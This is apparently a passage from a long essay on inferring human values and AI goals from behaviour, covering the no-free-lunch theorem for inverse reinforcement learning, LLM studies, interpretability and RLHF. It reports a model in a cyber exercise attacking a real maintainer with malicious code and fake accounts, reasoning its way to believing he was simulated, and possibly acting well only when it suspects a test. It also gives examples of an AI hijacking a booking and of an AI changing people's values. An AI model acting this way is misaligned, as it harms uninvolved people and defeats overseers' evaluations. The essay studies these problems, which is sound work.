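Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o can be very good at tracking beliefs. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude correctly identified the beliefs of all 455 characters in 91 stories. But models still have trouble inferring goals from actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even leading models do worse as plans get longer and the list of possible goals grows, and that they are overconfident when they have seen only a few actions.

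*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether language models can infer what users want from plans based on mistaken beliefs. In its motivating example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. In the experiment, a model was given some of a user's goals and the plan the user expected a robot to follow, which relied on false beliefs about the robot's situation. The model had to identify which results of the plan the user wanted and which were side effects.

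The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers and 44% in puzzles about stacking blocks. It named all the hidden goals and nothing extra in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle. Gemma-4-26B did so in 8% to 32% of cases. These are mid-sized models, and there is no human score to compare them with. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the same plan can be the best one for several sets of goals. None of the models asked the user a question until told to. When they did ask, their answers improved greatly in some types of puzzle.

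Models can also infer a preference that the evidence doesn't show. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice shows only that people like more money. GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and tended to favor Tenits in its own choices.

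### Whose assumptions are they?

A model might agree with people about whether someone behaved well and still disagree about what that person wanted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with 867 people in two groups. Both the models and the people judged a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for treatment that never happened, and who either reports it or keeps quiet. Most of the models ranked the physician's character much as people did. But on a six-point scale, they rated the physician's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower.

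In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same tendency in four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also asked Gemma 4 12B to explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or stayed silent. People given the same story mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. Gemma can therefore recognize malice, but it seems to have a lower prior for it than people do.

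Wu and Shi checked whether Gemma answered this way because training had taught it not to accuse a whistleblower of malice. They measured how strongly its internal activity represented each motive just before it answered. The internal signal for malice was weak too, so its answers weren't masking a harsher assessment. But its ratings of duty and concern for others were higher than the internal signals for those motives would justify.

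The results show only that a model's assumptions may differ from those of the people it learned from, even when it reaches the same verdicts. We can't say the models were wrong about the physician, who is fictional and has no real motives.

The writers also disagree with each other. One columnist may tell the dieter that the cake was a lapse, while another says that the real mistake is feeling guilty about it. A model can repeat both opinions, but an assistant that serves the dieter lunch has to choose between them. Telling the model about the person may not be enough. Wu and Dreher gave each model the wording and the mix of ages, genders and student status that matched each of two human groups. The human groups had differed by 0.34 points in how much duty they saw in the physician's motives, but no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 between the two groups. The human groups had also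 been recruited differently, so the gap may have had other causes, but the models showed little sign of adjusting to the people they were meant to represent.

### Using a model to discount mistakes

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model's assumptions to infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method assumes Boltzmann rationality with the same amount of noise in every choice. Horter and colleagues let the noise vary through β, which is 1/σ, so a low β means a lot of noise. They had a language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

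β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. If someone says that tails is due after three heads and the judge puts D at 0.9, β is about 0.02. The choice then looks almost like a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so it has little influence on them. If D is 0.1, β is about 0.98 and the choice counts almost fully.

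They tested this on simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β answered only about 1.7% of new questions correctly, because it had learned the bias. With the adjusted β, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

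The judge in this test was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and for some biases it consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by checking 20 labeled examples of each bias and reversing the judge's verdicts where necessary. This illustrates Armstrong's point about labels, because the researchers could not have learned which verdicts to reverse from more unlabeled choices. On a smaller set of questions, a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, picked out the biased answer 98% of the time without this correction.

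These questions had agreed right answers, as questions about the gambler's fallacy do, but the case of the woman who asks for an anesthetic during labor has none. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it for biases that psychologists have long studied, but that defense doesn't cover many of the choices where people would most like help.

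### Did human values turn out to be easier to identify?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should change some minds about how hard alignment is. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had described a *value identification problem*, the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes as people would. In 2016 Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

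Barnett separates three achievements: an AI that understands human values but might lie about them or stay silent, a function people can consult for reliable judgments of how good an outcome is, and an AI that pursues the outcomes this function rates highly. Barnett claims that GPT-4 made progress on the second, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgment. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and the wish is granted by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 can recognize that this isn't what the person meant.

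In Barnett's summary of MIRI's reply, MIRI's researchers never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting it to care about those values, and GPT-4's good answers don't show that it does. Barnett accepts this, but maintains that the researchers had also expected the function to be hard to build.

On that narrower question, Barnett has a good case. A model that can identify which acts are mistakes supplies much of what Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing from behavior. But Barnett's standard is a function "about as good as humans", and people share some of their mistakes. The student's friend, for example, also thought two weeks was plenty. A language model may do better than the friend because its training text includes research on the planning fallacy, but it has no such advantage with mistakes that nobody has noticed.

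Critics in the forum discussion also distinguished giving sensible answers to everyday questions from finding a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a thousand. An assistant that uses the model to compare two plans will rarely run into an error. But if it searches a million plans for the one the model rates highest, about a thousand will be misjudged, and the top-rated plan may well be one of them.

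Even a correct judgment may not lead to a good action. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, the Claude model that identified every character's beliefs in the 91 stories proposed the best plan for only 309 of the 455 characters. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the summary of a paper that treats loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as a bias. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after seeing the summary, compared with 1.09 times without it. The researchers had told it to answer using only the information in the summary, which may have encouraged copying. Both results are about competence and don't show what a model is trying to achieve.

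### What a complete record of someone's life can leave out

An assistant could also learn about one particular person from an archive of their messages and diaries over many years. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a limit on what can be learned this way. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only the archive must then be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however large the archive grows.

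For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a church, decline, or postpone the decision. In one world she would prefer to join, and in the other she would prefer to postpone. She has never expressed this preference, and every message and every report of her feelings is the same in both worlds. The assistant sees the same archive in both, so it must recommend joining with the same probability, q. It is right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second, so in at least one world its probability of being right is no more than a half.

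Alpay and Alpay present this as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They think the assistant should report that the question is unresolved. This differs from advising her to postpone, which is one of her three options and may be the wrong one.

The limit doesn't apply if she reliably says what she prefers, if someone can run an experiment that would turn out differently in the two worlds, or if there is a good reason to rule one of them out. A language model has information about other people, but that doesn't rule out either world for her. If 80% of people with an archive like hers wanted to postpone, an assistant that always recommends postponing would be wrong about the other 20% and couldn't identify them from their archives.

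Some choices are new, so a model can't learn from how other people have made them. Texts written before the airplane contain many opinions about trespassers but none about aircraft overhead, so a model trained only on those texts would have to guess what Sotala's landowners would accept.

An archive can also fill up with an assistant's own guesses. If one daily summary says that the woman is drawn to joining, and later summaries copy it, a single guess can look like several pieces of evidence. Alpay and Alpay tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 invented cases, asking each question twice with the answers in a different order. The model got 45 of 64 answers right when each record's source was labeled. When the researchers added five copies of a false summary, also labeled, it got 32 right, the score expected from guessing. The score returned to 45 only when they removed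 the summaries before the model saw them. Larger models may be harder to mislead.

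## Does the same limit apply to reading an AI system's goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to any agent with a policy, including an AI system. If we allow any planner, the system's behavior fits every reward function. Its developers know which rewards they used in training, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that usually accompanied those rewards.

An assistant needs to know the student's goals in order to help, while a developer mostly needs to know an AI system's goals in order to predict what it will do in untested situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the complete policy and can already predict everything the agent will do, but a developer sees only the part of the policy that shows up in tests.

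### Two agents that pass the same tests

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much those tests can reveal. Like Dennett, they treat beliefs and goals as tools for prediction. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

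Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent has a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what.
- The agent is *grounded*, which means that its world model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the test environment.
- The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The observer can see how much utility each outcome gives the agent.

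The observer therefore knows what the agent wants and how it chooses. The only unknown is what the agent believes about situations outside the tests.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody can tell which kind a patient is. Two kinds have normal blood pressure and three don't. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The table shows which treatments work in the tests, and what two possible agents believe would work with the second drug.

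| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in tests | Works in tests | Agent 1 expects with the drug | Agent 2 expects with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | A | A | A |
| 2 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 3 | Not normal | A | Neither | B |
| 4 | Not normal | B | A | B |
| 5 | Not normal | Neither | A | B |
| Success rate | | A 60%, B 40% | A 80%, B 20% | A 40%, B 80% |

Both agents correctly choose A in the tests. With the second drug, Agent 1 still chooses A, but Agent 2 switches to B. They have the same goal and the same way of choosing, so even an observer who knew their goals couldn't predict which treatment an agent would choose.

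### How much do the tests rule out?

The tests do narrow the possibilities. Let the gap be how much higher the agent thinks A's success rate would be than B's if everyone had normal blood pressure. Before any tests, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1. Afterwards,

gap ≥ P(normal and A works) − P(normal and B works) − P(not normal)

The second drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already normal, so the agent's beliefs about them must match the test results. It could believe anything about the others. Assuming that A would fail for all of them and B would work for all of them gives the lowest gap, 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This is what Agent 2 believes. The opposite assumption gives an upper limit of 0.8. Since the gap could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

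The observer can do better when the new situation resembles the tests. Suppose 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure. Suppose also that 60% of all patients had normal blood pressure and were helped by A, while 30% had normal blood pressure and were helped by B. The gap would then be at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the agent would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that no better rule is possible, because whenever their condition does not rule out an action, some world model fits all the tests and makes that action the best one.

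Testing the agent in more environments tightens the limits, which it could not do for the reversed pair. But if the agent learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and the observer has no idea how, the tests rule out nothing. The tests also can't show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any behavior is consistent with that belief.

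This all assumes the observer can see what the agent is pursuing. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent with its own idea of health, which the observer can't see. If the agent counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy, the lower limit on the gap falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's idea of health relates to recovery, the limit returns to −1, and the observer can't make any prediction about the new situation.

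### From computations to beliefs and goals

An obvious response is to look inside the system. Developers can read every number in a neural network and rerun it with some of them changed, which nobody can do with a brain.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the problem of radical interpretation to AI systems. Davidson's interpreter had only behavior to work from, while Lewis's had all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted. Chalmers wants to infer what a system believes and wants from the facts about its computations.

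Researchers can already find patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts, such as cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough to identify the system's goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans." We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, because believing that a war has started is different from having a war as a goal.

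Chalmers proposes the challenge of *thought logging*, which is to build a system that records another system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A full record would have to include currently inactive attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers considers thought logging a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible. Existing work has sometimes covered belief and knowledge, but has rarely covered other attitudes, such as goals.

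Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He uses "goal" and "representation" in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Suppose we open the thermostat and find the two numbers without labels. If we warm the sensor, the number that changes is the temperature reading. The other number, at which the heating stops, is the goal.

To reach this conclusion, we have to assume that a reading stands for whatever normally causes it, and that a goal is what the system acts to bring about. Neither assumption comes from the wiring. Someone who rejected the second could say that the thermostat hates 70 degrees and always does what it hates, and that claim would be consistent with the wiring. Still, these assumptions are easier to defend than most of those we need for people, and Lewis would say that they are part of what we mean by a goal.

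Looking inside the medical agents could be very useful. Each agent should contain a state that represents A's chance of success, and in the tests that state should correspond to 60%. If we find that state, we can describe the second drug to the agent before any patient takes it and see whether the state moves to 80% or 40%.

However, the state might represent something that only coincides with success in the tests, such as whether patients say they feel better, and the second drug could produce one without the other. We would then have the same problem as before, except that we would be uncertain about what an internal state means instead of what the agent will do. This is the symbol-grounding problem we saw with Alice's poker algorithm. More experiments on the network can rule out many wrong labels, so access to the internals makes the problem smaller, but we still have to assume something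 about what the state means.

### Changing what a model has read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a rough thought log. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, used such records to investigate a real incident.

In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated target. The model instead attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

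In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas." It may have wanted to complete the exercise without harming anyone and wrongly believed the maintainer was fictional. Or it may have wanted to complete the exercise and cared little about the harm. Both explanations fit the attack, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do if it believed the maintainer was real.

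*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona." They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

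With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 clarifications the model continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

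### What can the replay exclude?

The replay is strong evidence against the simplest version of the false-belief explanation, that the model would have stopped if told the maintainer was real. The effect of the explicit ban shows that whether the model attacked depended on what it read.

But changing what the model had read didn't necessarily change what it believed. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. A false belief could therefore have returned while it worked. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that thought its target was simulated would have been right, despite what the summary said. Järviniemi and colleagues think this doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

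They suspect that the model's goal was influencing its beliefs, which they call motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

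If this is right, correcting the model's beliefs is a poor way to find out its goals, because it will look for reasons to return to whichever belief lets it finish the task. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs match the evidence from its tests, so their limits wouldn't apply to a model like this either.

The model might also have failed to use what it knew. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs in the replay included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A model could be able to recognize the harm and give it some weight, but not consider it while working on a hard problem. The planning fallacy involves a similar failure. We can't tell from the replay whether the explicit ban worked because it reminded the model of the harm or because the model gives more weight to instructions than to harm.

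A false belief is a more natural explanation of a model's behavior when the model has been told something false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after the test instructions wrongly told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these cases biased toward concluding that it was in a simulation.

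AISI's researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's written reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. Like the two medical agents, these two models might behave differently from each other in a new situation, such as one where an attack was easier. Their written reasoning is evidence of this, but it may not show what determined their actions.

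Even Opus 5.5's good result is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised the possibility far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better goals or are better at recognizing tests. A model that always avoids harm and a model that avoids it only when it suspects a test could both get a perfect score.

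## Does the result matter for building AI that serves people?

Companies have built assistants that many people find useful without solving the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, so some critics conclude that the no-free-lunch result matters little in practice. Armstrong thinks that it matters whenever a programmer has to decide what counts as a mistake, and that programmers face this decision in ordinary work.

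### How assumptions get into a clickbait filter

Armstrong's example is a company, such as Facebook, that wants to show its users less clickbait. Its programmers might proceed like this:

1. They choose some examples of clickbait and record how people engage with them.
2. They train a neural network to find other posts that people engage with in the same way.
3. They label the clear cases among those posts, both clickbait and not, and retrain the network.
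4. They repeat this a few times, look inside the network for errors, and audit its decisions once it is running.

Armstrong thinks this could work, and the same steps would produce a network that recognizes photos of dogs. But programmers who label dogs are approximating a fairly objective definition, which clickbait doesn't have. Clickbait is roughly a post that people are likely to click but wouldn't ultimately want to see. That definition involves a preference as well as behavior, so nobody can label a post without some view about when people click by mistake.

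Suppose 30% of users click on a story about a celebrity's secret illness, and 30% click on one about a flood in their town. Most readers leave both pages within ten seconds. A programmer will probably label the celebrity story as clickbait, assuming its readers left disappointed, but keep the flood story, assuming its readers quickly found out whether their street was safe. If many people enjoy ten seconds of gossip, the programmer is wrong about the celebrity story, and more data on clicks and reading times won't reveal the mistake because they are identical for both stories.

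Later choices add more assumptions. If an audit shows that the filter has removed horoscopes, a programmer may put them back and call it fixing a bug. But that programmer has decided that people who read horoscopes really want to. Armstrong doesn't object to this, because people judge each other in similar ways, and there may be no other method until someone solves the general problem. He wants programmers to notice when they make these judgments, since their users may judge differently. He also expects a filter that relies on such judgments to fail on new kinds of post and need patching with further assumptions.

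Programmers already knew their labels were subjective, but the theorem shows that the company can't eventually replace those judgments with more clicks. The company could also ask readers whether they were glad they clicked. This would help, but someone who reads gossip every day may also say that they want to see less of it, and the company then has to decide whether to rely on the survey or the clicks.

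### Are reasonable assumptions enough?

One commenter on Armstrong's essay about the button-pressing agent argued that the need for assumptions was no great obstacle, because "we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from." The commenter thought that a single choice, such as making a sandwich instead of stabbing oneself, was reason enough to discard the reversed and indifferent pairs. The commenter also argued that Armstrong had shown only that one assumption, simplicity, doesn't work, and compared this to finding that zero doesn't solve an equation and concluding that the solution must be very hard to find.

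Another participant replied that any such assumption will be wrong in some cases. For example, an AI might assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people's actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, made a dystopian future more likely than random actions would, the AI would conclude that people prefer the dystopia. This reply is hard to dismiss, because the assumption that causes the error is the same one that excludes the reversed pair.

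Armstrong answered that nobody had defined the natural assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work. He said he didn't want to abandon the method and was trying to get around his own result. By then the two sides mainly disagreed about how much work was left.

Another commenter doubted that the absurd decompositions were real alternatives. The commenter's example was a chess program that scores each move and picks the highest score. A second version reverses the sign of every score and picks the lowest. If the second version runs on a computer where the bit that marks a number as negative has the opposite meaning, exactly the same wires carry signals as in the original. The difference between the rational and anti-rational versions therefore seems to lie in how we describe the machine. The commenter suggested that feelings could settle the matter for people. If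 misery is bad in itself, a machine that understood what misery is like wouldn't need to assume that people avoid it on purpose.

Armstrong agreed that a reward function is an interpretation, but replied that people who avoid misery might be doing so by accident while trying to avoid happiness. The choice of interpretation also matters for an AI assistant, because two equally accurate descriptions of the same physical system can lead it to do opposite things.

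The conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper also disagreed about the result's importance. One observed that researchers usually use inverse reinforcement learning to copy someone who performs well, and complained that the paper involved no human subjects and offered few solutions. Another praised the paper for giving researchers a theoretical reason to study human irrationality.

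*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two research traditions that may explain the split. Economists mainly want to understand the world, so they ask whether their data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Reinforcement learning researchers mainly want to act in the world, so they ask whether they can compute a policy that works. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a problem for anyone who needs the true model, but someone who only needs a good policy can ignore it until a wrong model leads to a bad action.

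### What does the theorem rule out?

In narrow value learning, where a system learns what people want in a single task, a wrong model often does little harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the examples of buying groceries, planning a trip and solving math homework. People usually know how they want to balance price against quality, or time against comfort, so a single reward function can represent what they want fairly well. If the inferred reward function is slightly wrong, the system can't do much damage outside that task.

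In ambitious value learning, an AI would learn an explicit utility function from human behavior and then maximize it. Shah presents this as an attempt to solve the *specification problem*, which is to define the behavior we would want from an AI, leaving aside how to compute it. The AI is meant to do better than people do, so it needs an account of their mistakes. In Shah's reading, the theorem shows that the AI can't learn this account from the same behavior without more assumptions. Shah adds that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the usual techniques for keeping machine learning models simple won't help either.

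Shah concluded that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong goal. In the discussion under Shah's essay, a reader pointed out that someone with different experiences would have different values, so putting a person through many simulated lives might not reveal any one set of values. Another reader suspected that their own values would have been different if they had read the same moral thinkers in another order. Shah replied that anyone who takes this problem seriously should doubt every plan in which an AI maximizes a utility function, whether or not it learns the function from behavior.

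Shah also doubts that advanced AI has to work this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah said that neither people nor AI systems trained by current methods divide neatly into objectives and intelligence. Shah expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to notice problems and correct them. Shah's extremely rough guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about that risk. If developers can build useful AI without a utility function to maximize, they don't need the project that the theorem rules out.

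That conclusion depends on what developers choose to build, and they may want systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful. Even an assistant with no utility function would have to do something when the student's habits conflict with their wishes.

### Can an assistant avoid judging mistakes?

An AI assistant can avoid splitting behavior into values and mistakes by imitating people. An assistant that imitates the student will hand in papers late, but developers can give it better examples, such as the work of students who finish on time. To choose those examples, they have to judge which students are making mistakes. A student who finishes on time by giving up sleep could count as a good example or a bad one.

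Following instructions seems safer because the person decides what happens, but a machine can take an instruction too literally, and the instruction itself can be a mistake. The first problem used to be the main worry. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls fearing that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. Dragan no longer has this fear, since a language model can predict that someone probably cares about the house of cards. But common sense doesn't settle what to do when the instruction is a mistake. If the student says "remind me to start two weeks before the deadline", an assistant that simply obeys will make the student late. An assistant that instead mentions how long the last paper took has already inferred that two weeks may be too short and that the student would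 want to know.

The assistant could also ask the student, which may be the best option here because a single question could prevent the missed deadline. But most people don't want to answer questions about every choice they make, so the assistant has to guess which choices are likely to be mistakes. The student may also answer "Do you want to start writing tonight?" differently from "Do you want to risk being late again?", and then the assistant has to decide which answer to trust.

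Shah suggests aiming for AI that is *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want and lets them correct it. This is the most promising of these approaches, because the assistant doesn't need to be right the first time. If it deletes the draft, the student can object and get the draft back. Dragan points out that a model that merely misunderstands people has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people should get many chances to correct it. The greater danger is a model that predicts people would object and pursues its goal anyway.

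Even a corrigible assistant has to recognize which interventions are corrections. If the student demands at three in the morning that the assistant delete the draft, the demand may be a correction or a mistake.

Some researchers want the AI to stay uncertain about the person's reward function. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* says that most researchers don't expect this uncertainty to produce a utility function that is safe to maximize, though it may be useful for other reasons. An uncertain AI still needs a planner to interpret what people tell it, and if it considered the reversed planner plausible, it could take "stop" to mean "carry on."

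### What does training on comparisons assume?

Developers of language models commonly combine these approaches by training a model to imitate good answers to instructions, then adjusting it using people's comparisons between answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this method draws on several fields, each with its own assumptions about what a preference is. In practice, researchers judge the method by how well the model performs particular skills, and don't measure how closely it matches particular values.

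The standard version assumes that the people who compare answers are Boltzmann-rational, and it also needs them to see what matters. In an example from Dragan, a user asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only a confirmed reservation and gives it a thumbs up.

Suppose raters who see only the result prefer this confirmation to an honest "no tables left" 88% of the time. With σ at 1, training will give the stolen reservation about 2 units more reward than the honest answer. If the raters had seen how the AI got the table, they might have preferred the honest answer just as strongly, and the stolen reservation would have received about 2 units less. Hiring more raters with the same limited view would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Dragan describes research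 in which this kind of training improved a model's scores from human evaluators while its true performance got worse.

If the model has learned what people want, developers could try asking it instead of the raters. Dragan considers this very promising but found the answers unreliable in 2024. One question was whether to make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too costly to provide. The model's answer was no when it had to explain its reasoning, but yes when it only had to answer yes or no.

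Another assumption is that people's preferences don't depend on the system they are rating. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. Suppose 60% of users prefer long answers when they first try an assistant, and 90% prefer them after a year of getting long answers. They may have discovered that long answers are better, or the assistant may have changed their taste. A developer who measures only how well the assistant satisfies expressed preferences will record the same success in both cases.

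### Are values a reward function at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they need to choose. It rejects an idea behind much of this debate, that a person's values are an existing reward function that can be recovered. On this account, people first evaluate the options by several standards, then weigh the standards against each other where they can, and then decide. The student might have no fixed rate of exchange between good work and friendship until they have to choose between another week of writing and a visit to a friend.

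Developers who train a model on comparisons usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or more truthful. The raters are applying a standard that the developer chose, and may not be expressing a personal preference. So the comparisons can teach the model to meet that standard, but they don't reveal a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

*Beyond Preferences* proposes training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant wouldn't claim to be certain what a person values. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options and leave the decision to them. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them and would respect other people's preferences too.

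People can discuss and decide what good assistance is, as they have for doctors and lawyers, so nobody has to infer it from behavior. This is a strong argument against the view that the theorem makes it hopeless to build AI that serves people.

However, the standards don't specify what a particular user wants. *Beyond Preferences* accepts that an assistant still has to learn this, and suggests that resource rationality may get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The description of the role also includes judgments about mistakes. For example, if someone wants to hurt another person out of anger, a good assistant might dissuade them from acting against their "better nature". Few people would disagree with that judgment, but people do disagree about whether the dieter's better self is the one that enjoys cake or the one that counts calories. The proposal's advantage is that people can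 see and dispute the assumption, which is difficult when it is hidden in a programmer's labels.

### Could an AI gain by changing the person?

It might also be easier for an AI assistant to change what someone wants than to provide it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative ads, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like the products. Their more extreme examples include propaganda, drugs and forced brain surgery.

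In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an AI can either leave a person alone or pick any reward function and turn the person into someone who maximizes it perfectly. Two descriptions then fit everything the changed person does. Either the person has new values and is satisfying them, or the person's values are the same and the AI has *overridden* them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret by their own reward function. This definition separates manipulative ads from informative ones only once somebody has decided which reward function is the person's own.

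Now suppose the AI isn't completely sure. It gives a small probability ε to the possibility that the new values would really be the person's values after the change. Then

expected value of changing the person = ε × (how well the new values do) + (1 − ε) × (how well the old values do)

Suppose a woman could collect up to 100 points in an ideal world, but her circumstances allow only 50. The AI could turn her into someone who cares only about humming and hums all day, but otherwise lives almost exactly as before. Let ε be 1%.

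| The AI's choice | If only her old values count (99%) | If her new values count (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| Make her love humming | 49.9 | 100 | 50.4 |

In this example, an AI that maximizes expected value will change her values whenever ε is more than about 0.2%. The AI chooses the new values, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and do little harm by her old standards. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a tiny probability.

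An AI that was certain of her old values would have no reason to make her love humming. But it could still gain by changing anyone who makes mistakes. If the student gets 0 by missing the deadline, an AI that rewires the student into a perfect planner gets 1. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that serves people well shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot "would take control away from an irrational human." By their definition, even leaving the student alone counts as overriding, because the student could have done better. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

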